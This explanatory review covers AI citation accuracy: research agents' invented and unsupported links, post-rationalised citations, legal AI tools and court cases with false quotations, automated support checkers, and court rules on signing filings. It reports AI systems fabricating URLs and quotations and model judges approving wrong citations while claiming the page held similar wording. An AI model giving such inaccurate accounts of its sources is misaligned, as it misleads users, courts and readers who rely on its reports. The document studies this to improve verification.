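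| GPT-4.1 with search | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent | 13.3% | 5.2% |

None of GPT-4.1's failed links had a saved copy. Rao and colleagues suggest that the model may have made up addresses instead of copying them from search results, an error that a registry would prevent. OpenAI's agent seems to have retrieved real pages, some of which were no longer online. A more up-to-date search index would help with those dead links.

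Rao and colleagues call their estimates of invented links conservative. That is doubtful, because the Wayback Machine has no copy of many real pages. If such a page goes offline, the method counts its address as invented.

In a larger test with 2,177 expert questions and 168,021 links, 8.2 percent of links from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 failed. The rate varied by subject, and for Claude it was 4.0 percent in mathematics and 17.4 percent in healthcare.

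Letting models test their own links removed most of the failures. Rao and colleagues gave the same three models a small program that checks an address and asked them to correct their answers to 435 questions. They report that failed links fell below 1 percent for every model, but they also list 1.8 percent of GPT-5.1's final links as probably invented, so its true failure rate must have been higher. The program couldn't classify another 10 to 20 percent of links, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated visitors. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, did worse because it kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged.

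### Working links that don't support the claim

A working link shows only that a page exists. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on research questions. They checked whether each cited link worked, and used a language model to judge whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence citing it and whether it supported the facts in that sentence.

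| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Checking whether the links open would reveal almost nothing wrong with GPT-5.4's reports, though more than half of its citations failed the factual test. Newer versions weren't always better, since Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Claude Opus 4.5.

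More searching made the citations less accurate. When Onweller and colleagues limited GPT-5.4 to two tool calls, such as searches, 78.6 percent of its citations passed the factual test, compared with only 16.7 percent at a limit of 150. Claude Opus 4.6's pass rate fell from 80.0 to 57.9 percent. Links still worked and pages stayed on topic, so the researchers suspect that the models fail to keep facts matched to the pages they came from.

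The scoring may explain part of the decline. Onweller and colleagues judged each citation separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages could fail against both. Longer searches probably produce more such sentences. The researchers also applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including any the writer hadn't meant it to cover. Both rules make the test stricter than most readers would be.

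The measured rate of unsupported citations depends on how a study defines support. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, scored the same answers with five automated checkers. Depending on the checker, about 3 to 18 percent of the citations were rated unsupported. A difference between two models in one study is therefore more informative than a difference between two studies.

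Two large studies from 2025 found similar problems in older systems. In SourceCheckup, Kevin Wu and colleagues asked seven models 800 medical questions and used an automated check on about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30 percent of individual statements lacked support in the cited source, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the automated judgements largely agreed with them.

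The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC used only human judges. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems in 31 percent of the answers and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45 percent. The sourcing figure includes answers with missing sources as well as wrong or misleading ones, so it isn't a rate of unsupported citations.

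### Where a research agent loses the source

Most deep research agents divide the work among several models. In AI-Q, an open-source system from Nvidia, "searchers" extract or summarise text from web pages, "researchers" turn the results into notes, and an "orchestrator" writes the report. A fact can therefore be rewritten several times before it reaches the reader. Hirsch and colleagues compared each model's output with its input, which let them trace an unsupported sentence to the step where the error arose.

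In a test of AI-Q and two other open-source systems on 20 research tasks, the cited sources supported 58.7 percent of AI-Q's claims, 28.5 percent of MS-Agent's and 7.1 percent of TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit ran entirely on a small model.

Within AI-Q, text that a searcher had copied from a single page was wrong or misleading out of context in 3.8 percent of cases, while 70.8 percent of the sampled sentences in the researchers' rewritten notes had an error. This difference is weaker evidence for copying than it seems, because the tests were different. A copied extract could fail only by losing its context, whereas a note could also fail by omitting a citation.

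Summarising several pages together may cause more errors than paraphrasing does. MS-Agent's searchers summarised one page at a time in their own words, and 0.9 percent of those sentences had errors. The error rate was 62.0 percent when AI-Q's searchers summarised several pages together. A tool that can't avoid paraphrasing could at least paraphrase one source at a time.

In AI-Q's final reports, 84.7 percent of errors arose when the orchestrator wrote the text. About 70 percent of these were citation errors, such as leaving out one of the sources needed for a sentence that followed from the notes. The rest were hallucinations.

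Hirsch and colleagues then tried two small changes on 50 tasks. One replaced the researchers' notes with the text copied from the pages they cited. The other told the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

| Version of AI-Q | Claims with adequate support | Citations that are relevant to their claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% |
| Notes replaced with copied text | 69.7% | 94.1% |
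| Instruction to avoid uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% |

Neither change noticeably affected the quality of the reports. The gains in support were about five percentage points, but the standard error of each figure was three to four points, so a larger test might find a smaller effect. Even with copied text, about 30 percent of claims lacked adequate support.

### Legal research tools

Legal research tools have an advantage over general chatbots because the companies that sell them own large databases of real cases. In May 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues tested how much this helped, and they published the results in 2025. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it invented a case, misdescribed a real one or cited one that didn't apply. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research*, the rate was 17 percent for Lexis+ AI, 33 percent for Westlaw's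 AI-Assisted Research and 43 percent for GPT-4, which had no legal database. The products and the models behind them have since changed, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

A randomised trial from late 2024 supports the same conclusion. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues gave legal tasks to 127 law students. Those who used Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal documents, produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI. Students who used OpenAI's o1-preview, which did not retrieve documents, wrote better analysis but introduced hallucinations.

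The testing company Vals AI compared newer tools in July 2025. The legal products Alexi, Midpage and Counsel Stack answered 78 to 81 percent of questions accurately. ChatGPT with web search answered 80 percent accurately, and human lawyers 69 percent. Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on questions that required comparing the law of many states.

These results don't show how far legal tools have improved since Magesh's study, because Vals measured whether answers were right rather than counting hallucinations, and it didn't include Lexis or Westlaw. LLRX takes 80 percent accuracy to mean that one answer in five contains an error, but many of those errors may have nothing to do with citations.

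### *United States v. Farris*

In *United States v. Farris* (2026), a Sixth Circuit appeal over a drug sentence, the defendant's court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, filed an opening brief under the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results". CoCounsel is an AI tool from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. The file name made the judges suspicious, and they then found three problem citations.

| Authority | What the opening brief said | What the judges found |
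|---|---|---|
| Commentary on the Sentencing Guidelines | Quoted it as saying that knowing about a crime doesn't make someone a participant | The quoted words aren't there |
| *United States v. Washington* | Quoted it as holding that "simply facilitating the offense" isn't enough, and said that the court had reversed a similar increase | The quoted words aren't there, and the court had upheld the increase |
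| *United States v. Anthony* | Quoted it as finding no evidence that the defendant had directed anyone | The quoted words aren't there, and the defendant had conceded that he was a director and supervisor |

All three authorities exist, so an existence check would have passed them, but a quotation match would have flagged all three. If Howe had deleted the quotation marks, there would have been no quotations to match, yet the brief would still have misdescribed *Washington* and *Anthony*. The judges searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, so it is unlikely that someone had attached a genuine quotation to the wrong case.

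Howe told the court that a staff member had uploaded case documents to CoCounsel to create a first draft, which he then worked on for six hours. He prepared the reply brief the same way, and it repeated two of the quotations. He admitted that AI had produced all three false quotations and that he hadn't checked them properly. The judges removed him from the case, denied him payment for the appeal, ordered new briefs from another lawyer and referred the matter for possible discipline.

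The opinion shows that a brief drafted with a tool from a trusted legal publisher can contain false quotations. The judges didn't test CoCounsel, so the opinion can't be used to estimate how often it makes such errors. They relied on Howe's account and did not reproduce his instructions or the original draft, so it is unclear from the opinion which CoCounsel function his office used and whether it searched Westlaw's cases.

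If Howe's account is right, a model must have generated the three quotations, because software that copied them from the stored texts could not have produced words that weren't there. When Anthropic announced its Citations feature, it named Thomson Reuters as a customer that uses Claude to power CoCounsel. The opinion does not indicate whether the feature was active when Howe's office made its drafts.

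### Citations chosen after the answer

Some tools write the answer first and then look for a source to attach to each sentence. The result can look the same as an answer based on sources. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the statement, from a faithful one, whose source also influenced what the model wrote. A citation added after the answer is written can be correct but not faithful.

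A model can do something similar even if it has the documents in front of it. Asked for the capital of Germany, it could answer "Berlin" from memory and then cite whichever document contains that word, perhaps one about the city's nightlife. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. They tested for it in Command R+, a 2024 model designed to answer with citations:

1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
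2. The researchers took a few words from a cited statement and added them to a passage that the model hadn't cited for it.
3. The model answered the question again, and the researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for the same statement.

The added words were mostly short phrases such as "Emperor penguin", which are not a good reason to change a citation. Yet the model cited the altered passage in 57 percent of cases when the passage was relevant but previously uncited, and in 12 percent when the passage came from an unrelated document.

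The experiment didn't establish how often the model would have cited the altered passages without the added words. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with that control on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. They took four words from the model's answer and added them to a relevant passage it hadn't cited. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

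Citations moved in this way for 9.1 to 14.8 percent of statements on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on other web pages. The rates aren't directly comparable with the 57 percent for Command R+, because Wallat and colleagues counted only answers in which the original statement reappeared.

The control was important when the altered passage was one that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without the added words, the model cited such passages somewhere in its answer 100 percent of the time, because the researchers had chosen them for having a citation. The 79 to 90 percent rate with the added words was therefore not, by itself, evidence of post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations for the statement from which the words came, the added words accounted for 11 to 20 percentage points of the citation rate.

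Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. Two moved their citations about as often as the original, and the third slightly more often. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about seven percentage points or more, so training may have had a small effect, but it did not produce a large improvement.

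A citation that moves after an edit is only indirect evidence that the original citation was unfaithful. The altered cartoon summary contained the words "Heath Ledger plays the", and a hurried human might also have taken it for a source. The model may have used the article about Ledger the first time and changed its citation only because of the edit. Wallat and colleagues similarly acknowledge that adding text may change how the model arrives at its answer. Khan and Bhuyan's conclusion that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions is therefore less certain than their finding that a few matching words can redirect a citation.

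If a reader opens the source and finds clear support, it may not matter whether the model used the source to write the claim or found it afterward. Human authors also look up references for things they already know. The order matters more when the evidence is mixed, because a search for a passage that agrees with a finished sentence tends to miss passages that disagree. If an AI tool first concluded that night work permanently damages memory and then searched for support, it could quote the first half of Okafor and Lind's finding and never look for studies of recovery.

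## Judging whether the source supports the claim

Someone still has to decide whether the cited passage supports the claim, whether the model found its source before or after writing the sentence. Hashes and text searches can't do this because they compare characters, not meaning. "The drug lowered blood pressure" and "patients' readings fell on the medication" share almost no words, yet one could support the other. A passage that contradicts a claim often repeats its vocabulary. Goo and colleagues measured this overlap in SciFact, a set of scientific claims that people have labelled by whether a given passage supports them. They found that claims shared about as much vocabulary with passages that refuted them as with passages that supported them.

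### Exact quotations that mislead

In his dissent in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the right to marry "does not include a right to make a State change its definition of marriage". A brief could quote these words accurately from the published decision but wrongly present them as the Supreme Court's holding. The majority held that every state must license marriages between people of the same sex.

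A quotation can also leave out a condition that the finding depends on. Suppose Okafor and Lind's imaginary article contains the sentence "Among nurses who had slept less than five hours, a nap before the shift halved the number of errors." An AI could write in a report that a nap "halved the number of errors" among nurses. The quotation is continuous and exact, but the finding covers only nurses who had slept less than five hours.

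In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Supreme Court wrote that a court "may not substitute its own construction of a statutory provision for a reasonable interpretation" by a government agency. A brief could quote this accurately and still misstate the law, because the Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024).

All three quotations would pass a quotation match. A reader who opened the source could spot the first two errors, but could not learn from the *Chevron* opinion itself that it is no longer good law.

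### How an automated support check works

1. Split the text into single claims. "The drug is cheap and prevents strokes" contains two, and a source may support only one of them.
2. Pair each claim with the source cited for it.
3. Get the source and find the relevant passage, along with the text around it.
4. Give the claim and the passage to a model, which answers "supports", "contradicts" or "not enough evidence". Some checkers add "partially supports".
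5. Flag every claim with an answer other than "supports".

The model in step 4 can be an entailment model, a fairly small model trained on pairs of texts that people have labelled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. It can also be a large language model with written instructions, usually called a model judge. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error a judge has to detect, in which a text describes the Taylor series as a finite sum of terms and cites a calculus textbook. The textbook is relevant, but it contradicts the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum.

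Entailment models do poorly when the source is long and the claim is complicated. *Peerify* (2026) tests whether models can check peer reviewers' claims about a paper against the paper itself, with "partially supported" as one of four possible answers. It scores the models by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. No entailment model scored above 0.24. One was right on 51 percent of the claims in one set but had a macro-F1 of only 0.23, which suggests that it mostly gave the most common answer. The best large language models scored 0.45 to 0.50, which is still far from reliable.

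The retrieval in step 3 can cause errors before any model judges the claim. Goo and colleagues used a sliding window over the whole cited passage so that the checker could find support anywhere in it. Cutting the passage off after a fixed length instead made the rate of unsupported citations look several times higher.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Evaluations of AI text usually summarise a support check in two figures. As Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, define them, citation precision is the share of citations that fully or partly support their claim, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Suppose a short report makes four claims:

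| Claim | Citations | Citations that support it at least partly | Fully supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| B | 1 | 1, for half of the claim | No |
| C | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| D | 0 | 0 | No |

Four of the five citations give some support, so citation precision is 80 percent. Two of the four claims have full support, so citation recall is 50 percent. Deleting the useless citation for claim C would raise precision to 100 percent without improving the evidence for anything. (Citation recall describes a text, whereas the recall of a checker is its catch rate.)

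Claim D shows why a checker should also extract claims that have no citation. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, examined eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model. They confirmed no fabricated citations, but every proof relied on at least one important claim that the model had not justified. One proof rested on a false statement that a tool checking only citations would have skipped, because the model called it "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" without citing a source.

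### How often model judges agree with people

The results vary widely. At the high end, *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini with the majority vote of three human annotators on five tasks, with 200 samples each. Agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators also agreed well with each other, so the categories were probably clear.

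Leung and colleagues found lower agreement on a deliberately difficult report covering 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes. They had inserted errors into about 60 percent of its claims. Six models proposed labels for 624 pairs of claims and citations, and a human reviewer checked them all. Eight judges then decided whether each source supported its claim, and their kappa with the final labels ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. Two of the eight had also helped propose the labels, which may have raised their scores.

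The judges rejected nearly all claims that had been altered to reverse the truth, and about 86 percent of those with the subtlest changes, such as a mixture of true and false statements. But they also rejected 18 to 47 percent of the citations that did support their claims. The citation supported the claim in only 18 percent of the pairs, so false alarms would make up a much larger share of rejections in an ordinary report, where most citations are sound.

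Hwang and colleagues found the opposite bias, with a model judge that was more lenient than human researchers. Fifteen researchers assessed 80 claims from AI-written reports, with instructions to accept a claim only if the sources supported every part of it. The judge agreed with them on 69 percent of the claims and 75 percent of the individual citations. In 85 percent of the disagreements over claims, the judge accepted a claim that a researcher rejected. Some of the disagreement came from one AI system, Elicit, whose claims the researchers often found confusing. Without Elicit, agreement rose to 75 percent for claims and 81 percent for citations.

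A judge can therefore be too strict in one setting and too lenient in another, so its record on one benchmark doesn't show which way it will err elsewhere. Partial support seems to cause much of the difficulty. Leung and colleagues asked for a yes or no answer, but in 29 percent of the cases where the six labelling models disagreed, at least one gave half a point.

### Choosing how strict to be

Goo and colleagues tested five checkers on 208 SciFact pairs with human labels. These are the results as catch rates and false alarm rates:

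| Checker | Unsupported citations caught | Good citations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's judge | 92% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% |
| RAGAS | 96% | 70% |
| DeBERTa, an entailment model | 97% | 75% |

DeBERTa caught the most bad citations, but it also flagged three out of four good ones. The results differ mostly because some checkers are stricter than others. AttrScore-3B, GPT-4o and DeBERTa give each citation a score, and when the researchers adjusted the cut-offs so that all three caught the same share of bad citations, the three raised similar numbers of false alarms. When the researchers ran them on 300 sentences from AI research tools, 60 to 80 percent of the citations flagged by one checker were not flagged by another.

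The researchers propose choosing the cut-off with the help of human labels. The user collects *n* citations known to be unsupported, sorts their scores from lowest to highest, and takes the score at this position, rounded up to a whole number:

*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1) × target catch rate⌉

With 99 bad citations and a target of 90 percent, *k* is 90. The checker flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th-lowest score among the bad ones. A new bad citation is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the other 99, so the checker has at least a 90 percent chance of catching it.

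This guarantee holds only if new bad citations resemble the ones used to set the cut-off. Goo and colleagues set it using claims paired with the wrong passage from the same paper, which are fairly easy to reject. Their cut-off caught 90 percent of these mismatched pairs but only 37 percent of the unsupported claims in SciFact, where the passage is on the right topic but does not back the claim. Resetting the cut-off with harder examples restores the guarantee but gives people more flagged citations to review.

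### Real cases and wrong pages

Legal citations are harder to judge because two passages can discuss the same doctrine but support different propositions. Verma tested fourteen model configurations on citations from court opinions and briefs. The configurations caught 93 to 100 percent of the errors when Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, and 74 to 93 percent when the replacement was another case cited in the same opinion. When only the page number was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 percent in opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs, although the briefs contained few citations to specific pages.

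In one example, an opinion quoted a securities decision for the principle that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which deals with competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 approved the citation, and its response included a claim that page 371 had similar wording. About two-thirds of its mistaken approvals in this test included such a claim, which could easily convince a busy lawyer.

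Verma then told the models to look for the quoted words and to judge the cited page, not the general topic. The table shows how this affected the results for court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught, before | After | Good citations flagged, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
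| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |

Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more sceptical overall rather than more selective. That fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Claude Opus 4.6 caught 15 percentage points more errors while its false alarm rate rose by one point.

Wrong page numbers are also a hard test, because the case itself may well support the claim and the new page sometimes does too. Three legal analysts labelled a small sample and agreed with Verma's labels 88 percent of the time for opinions and 84 percent for briefs, so some of the models' apparent misses may have been correct.

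Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI could catch a more serious error, misdescribing what a case decided, in their appeal briefs and model-written case summaries. Their GPT-5 agent caught 83.2 percent of these misrepresentations. GPT-5 did better when it could look up the cases, catching 84.4 percent of errors of all types with search tools and 58.2 percent without them.

The excerpts were short, with a median of two citations each. The agent took about 15 steps per excerpt and reached its 30-step limit in nearly a third of them. The longest brief Liu and colleagues collected has more than 1,000 citations, so a full check at that pace would take thousands of steps. Nobody seems to have measured whether accuracy declines over a document that long.

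### Whether judges share the writer's errors

An AI judge from the same model family as the writer might repeat its mistakes, because both may have learned the same false claims from similar text. No study seems to have tested this directly by comparing a judge's error rates on citations by its own family and by others. Goo and colleagues list AI judges' preference for their own writing among their known faults, but preferring a style of prose is different from accepting a bad citation.

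The nearest evidence is how often Leung's eight judges agreed with one another on relevance and support. The pair that agreed most often, in 93.6 percent of decisions, came from different companies: OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The lowest figure was 76.9 percent, for two judges that differed greatly in strictness, and most pairs fell between 82 and 88 percent. If two judges were each right 85 percent of the time and made unrelated errors, they would agree on

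0.85² + 0.15² ≈ 0.75

or about 75 percent of decisions. The 85 percent is an assumption, but the higher observed figures suggest that judges from different companies tend to fail on the same citations. Using a judge from another family is still a sensible precaution. Its approval just counts for less than a truly independent opinion, and the several AI platforms used to check the *Noland* briefs did not keep the false quotations out of court.

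### How often human authors misstate their sources

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies that compared published statements with the sources cited for them, and found errors in 25.4 percent of medical references. The same pair's update, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), combined 46 studies covering 32,074 citing statements and found that 16.9 percent were wrong in some way and 8.0 percent seriously wrong.

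One study in the review classed "42 patients" as a minor error because the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome was a serious error because the sources it cited did not mention the condition.

The way errors were counted can explain the fall from 25.4 to 16.9 percent, so it doesn't mean that authors have become more careful. Many of the studies counted errors per reference, but authors cite each reference about 1.56 times on average. If 100 references appear in 156 statements and 25 of the statements are wrong, the error rate is 25 percent per reference but 16 percent per statement. When Baethge and Jergas recalculated the 28 older studies per statement, they got 17.0 percent, and they found no improvement since research on the subject began in the 1980s. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* makes a similar correction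 and gets 14.5 percent.

Results vary widely around these averages, and a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 percent. Many studies also count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that came from an earlier paper. Human raters don't always agree either. In the seven studies that measured agreement, the average kappa was 0.73, only slightly above that of the best of Leung's model judges.

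Human citation accuracy is a reasonable minimum standard for AI text but a poor goal. At a serious error rate of 8.0 percent, a paper with 62 citations to 40 references would contain about five serious errors. Demanding no errors would hold AI text to a standard the medical literature has never met. However, a human author has usually seen the source and can answer questions about it, while an AI tool can produce a hundred reports before anyone checks a citation. At that scale, matching the human error rate would add far more bad citations to the literature.

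Published studies define errors differently, so a fair comparison of AI and human citations would mix them together and have the same raters judge them without knowing which is which. An AI tool that did no worse than human authors in that test would be good enough for background material. When a claim decides a treatment or a court case, someone should read the source whether a person or an AI wrote the text, because an average error rate doesn't show whether that particular source supports the claim.

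### Overruled cases and citators

Lawyers use a citator to check whether a case is still good law. A citator is a database of the later decisions that cite a case and how they treated it. The main American ones are Shepard's, on Lexis, and KeyCite, on Westlaw. They distinguish decisions that followed a case from those that criticised, limited or overruled it, and put a warning symbol on cases with negative treatment. A red flag in KeyCite means the case is no longer good law on at least one point.

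The flag doesn't show whether the case is good law for the point a brief cites it for. When the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, it left standing the case's specific result, which concerned a Clean Air Act rule. A warning on *Chevron* is therefore decisive if a brief cites the case for deference to agencies, but not if it cites the case for the Clean Air Act result. The lawyer has to read the later decision to see which point the court rejected.

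The absence of a flag proves even less about the claim. A brief can misdescribe what a case decided even if every court still follows that case. A court can also reject a rule without naming all the older cases that applied it, so some of them may have no flag.

Liu and colleagues note that CourtListener, a free tool, has no information on whether a case is still good law. A checker built on it would therefore need another source to catch an overruled case.

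A list of overruled authorities can help a model judge catch outdated citations, but an incomplete list can make the judge worse. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with 48 internet standards that newer ones had replaced. Each judge saw an answer citing the old standard and the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. With a correct record of replacements, the judges caught nearly every outdated citation. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 old standards as still in force.

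| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the faulty record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 of 24 | 9 of 24 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

A warning that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma. It also brought back false alarms on older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. Technical standards are much simpler than case law, so the figures don't transfer directly to citators. Still, the experiment suggests running the citator as an ordinary lookup and having the model read the later decisions separately, so that a missing flag can't influence its answer.

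### A screen for a human reader

Suppose a report has 200 citations, of which 20 are unsupported, and a judge catches 85 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 15 percent of the good ones. Both rates are within the range of the tests above. The judge would flag 17 bad citations and 27 good ones, so a person would open 44 sources instead of 200. Of the 156 citations that passed, three would be bad, or about 2 percent, compared with 10 percent of the original 200. The large saving in work is a good argument for using a judge before a human reader.

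The same judge is much less convincing as a replacement for the reader. If it caught only 55 percent of the bad citations, as GPT-5 did with wrong pages in court opinions, it would miss nine. Those would tend to be the subtle ones, with the right topic and the right case, which a person skimming the approved citations is also likely to miss.

An AI judge's explanations can describe evidence that isn't in the source, but ordinary code can catch many of these errors. When the text under review contains a quotation, code can search the cited page for it. In Verma's test, when GPT-5 wrongly approved a citation with a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92 percent of the time. For other claims, the tool could require the judge to copy the sentence it relied on, then search the source for that sentence.

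Ali and Elawady place the support check last in their procedure for dissertations because it takes the most work, and they recommend it for a sample of citations, starting with those behind the central claims. Their pilot did not test this stage. A reader who screens citations with a model could open every flagged source and every source for a central claim, then a random sample of the citations that passed. If the sample has 50 citations and all are sound, the share of bad citations among all those that passed is probably below 6 percent.

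## Who runs the checks in courts and journals

The person who writes a citation can check it most easily, because they should already have the source open. If they skip the check, it falls to others who start with only the reference: first the court or journal that receives the document, then an opponent or peer reviewer, and finally a judge or editor.

| Who checks, and when | Cost | Access to full texts | Incentive |
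|---|---|---|---|
| Author, before submission | Low if the author has read the sources | Should already have them all | Weak while errors go unnoticed, strong after a penalty |
| Filing system or journal, on receipt | Seconds per lookup, plus staff time for every flag | Free catalogues, and whatever the institution subscribes to | Mixed, because false flags delay honest authors |
| Opponent or peer reviewer | Hours per document | Lawyers usually have a legal database, reviewers depend on their library | Fairly strong for an opponent, weak for an unpaid reviewer |
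| Judge or editor, before deciding | Hours taken from other cases or papers | Good for judges, variable for editors | Responsible for the result but short of time |

### The signature on a court filing

American courts make whoever signs a filing responsible for checking it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers and people representing themselves certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that their legal claims are warranted, as Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* explains. Judges can impose penalties for violations. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), which is advisory, applies lawyers' existing duty of competence to generative AI. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, but filing AI output without appropriate review can breach that duty.

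In the asylum appeal *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), unlicensed law graduates at the law firm wrote the legal arguments, and the lawyers who reviewed their drafts didn't normally check the citations. The firm said it had banned generative AI and told the graduates to check every citation themselves. Mike Singh Sethi still signed an opening brief with two nonexistent cases and two false quotations, according to the Ninth Circuit. He later offered two real cases with similar names as replacements, but neither supported the brief's claims.

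The judges fined Sethi and his colleague William Rounds $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before the court for six months. They wrote that it generally doesn't matter whether an error came from AI or from a person, because a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing, not by drafting.

For two years, every lawyer at the firm must also include a statement under penalty of perjury in each filing. The statement must disclose whether anyone used generative AI, name any tool used, and certify that the signing lawyer has personally reviewed the filing and that all citations and quotations "refer to existing authority". Read literally, that wording would allow a false quotation attributed to a real case, but the judges clearly expect more, since they held that lawyers must read the authorities they cite and represent them accurately.

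### Certificates and attached sources

The Fifth Circuit considered requiring every lawyer and self-represented litigant to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, recalls that the court received thirteen comments, many arguing that existing rules already required accurate filings. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder on its website instead.

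In *Fletcher*, a lawyer named Heather Hersh filed a reply brief with 16 false quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. The judges fined her $2,500 and wrote that the existing rules were well suited to such cases.

A certificate might not have stopped Hersh. In June 2025, in another case where a federal court had sanctioned her, she swore that her firm had taken measures to reinforce diligence, candour and adherence to court rules. She filed the reply brief in *Fletcher* about three months later.

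A certificate is a promise that may make a lawyer stop and think and makes a false statement easier to punish, but it gives readers no information about the source. If the source is attached, they can check the quotation themselves. Hersh attributed 15 of the 16 false quotations to nine court opinions and the other to her opponent's brief, which was already on file. If she had attached the opinions, a text search of them and the brief could have exposed all 16.

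Attached sources would also have shortened the dispute over where the quotations came from. Hersh claimed she relied on "publicly available versions of the cases" and named six databases. Elrod describes two of them as generative AI products. The judges searched the case summaries in three of the others and found none of the quotations, and the fourth had no summaries. If Hersh did take the quotations from an existing text, a hash bound to each one would have identified it.

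In *Thornton v. Flathead County*, a self-represented litigant cited three invented cases and used a false quotation. In January 2026, the federal court in Montana ordered the litigant to file hard copies of every cited authority, according to Charlotin. That same week, in *Parker v. Labat*, a federal court in Georgia required a lawyer to file a sworn statement, rather than copies, with every document, verifying that the lawyer had personally checked all citations and quotations. Both orders apply only to the person who made the errors. Paper copies are also awkward as evidence because someone has to scan them before software can search them.

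The Florida Supreme Court amended its rules in *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026) so that anyone who signs a filing represents that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule took effect on 15 June 2026 and covers people without lawyers. Penalties range from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

Under the same rule, signers vouch for the document's other grounds only to the best of their knowledge, information and belief. The new clause on citations has no such qualification, so it seems stricter. A wrong volume number obviously breaks the requirement that sources be "accurately cited", but the text doesn't specify whether a misdescribed holding does.

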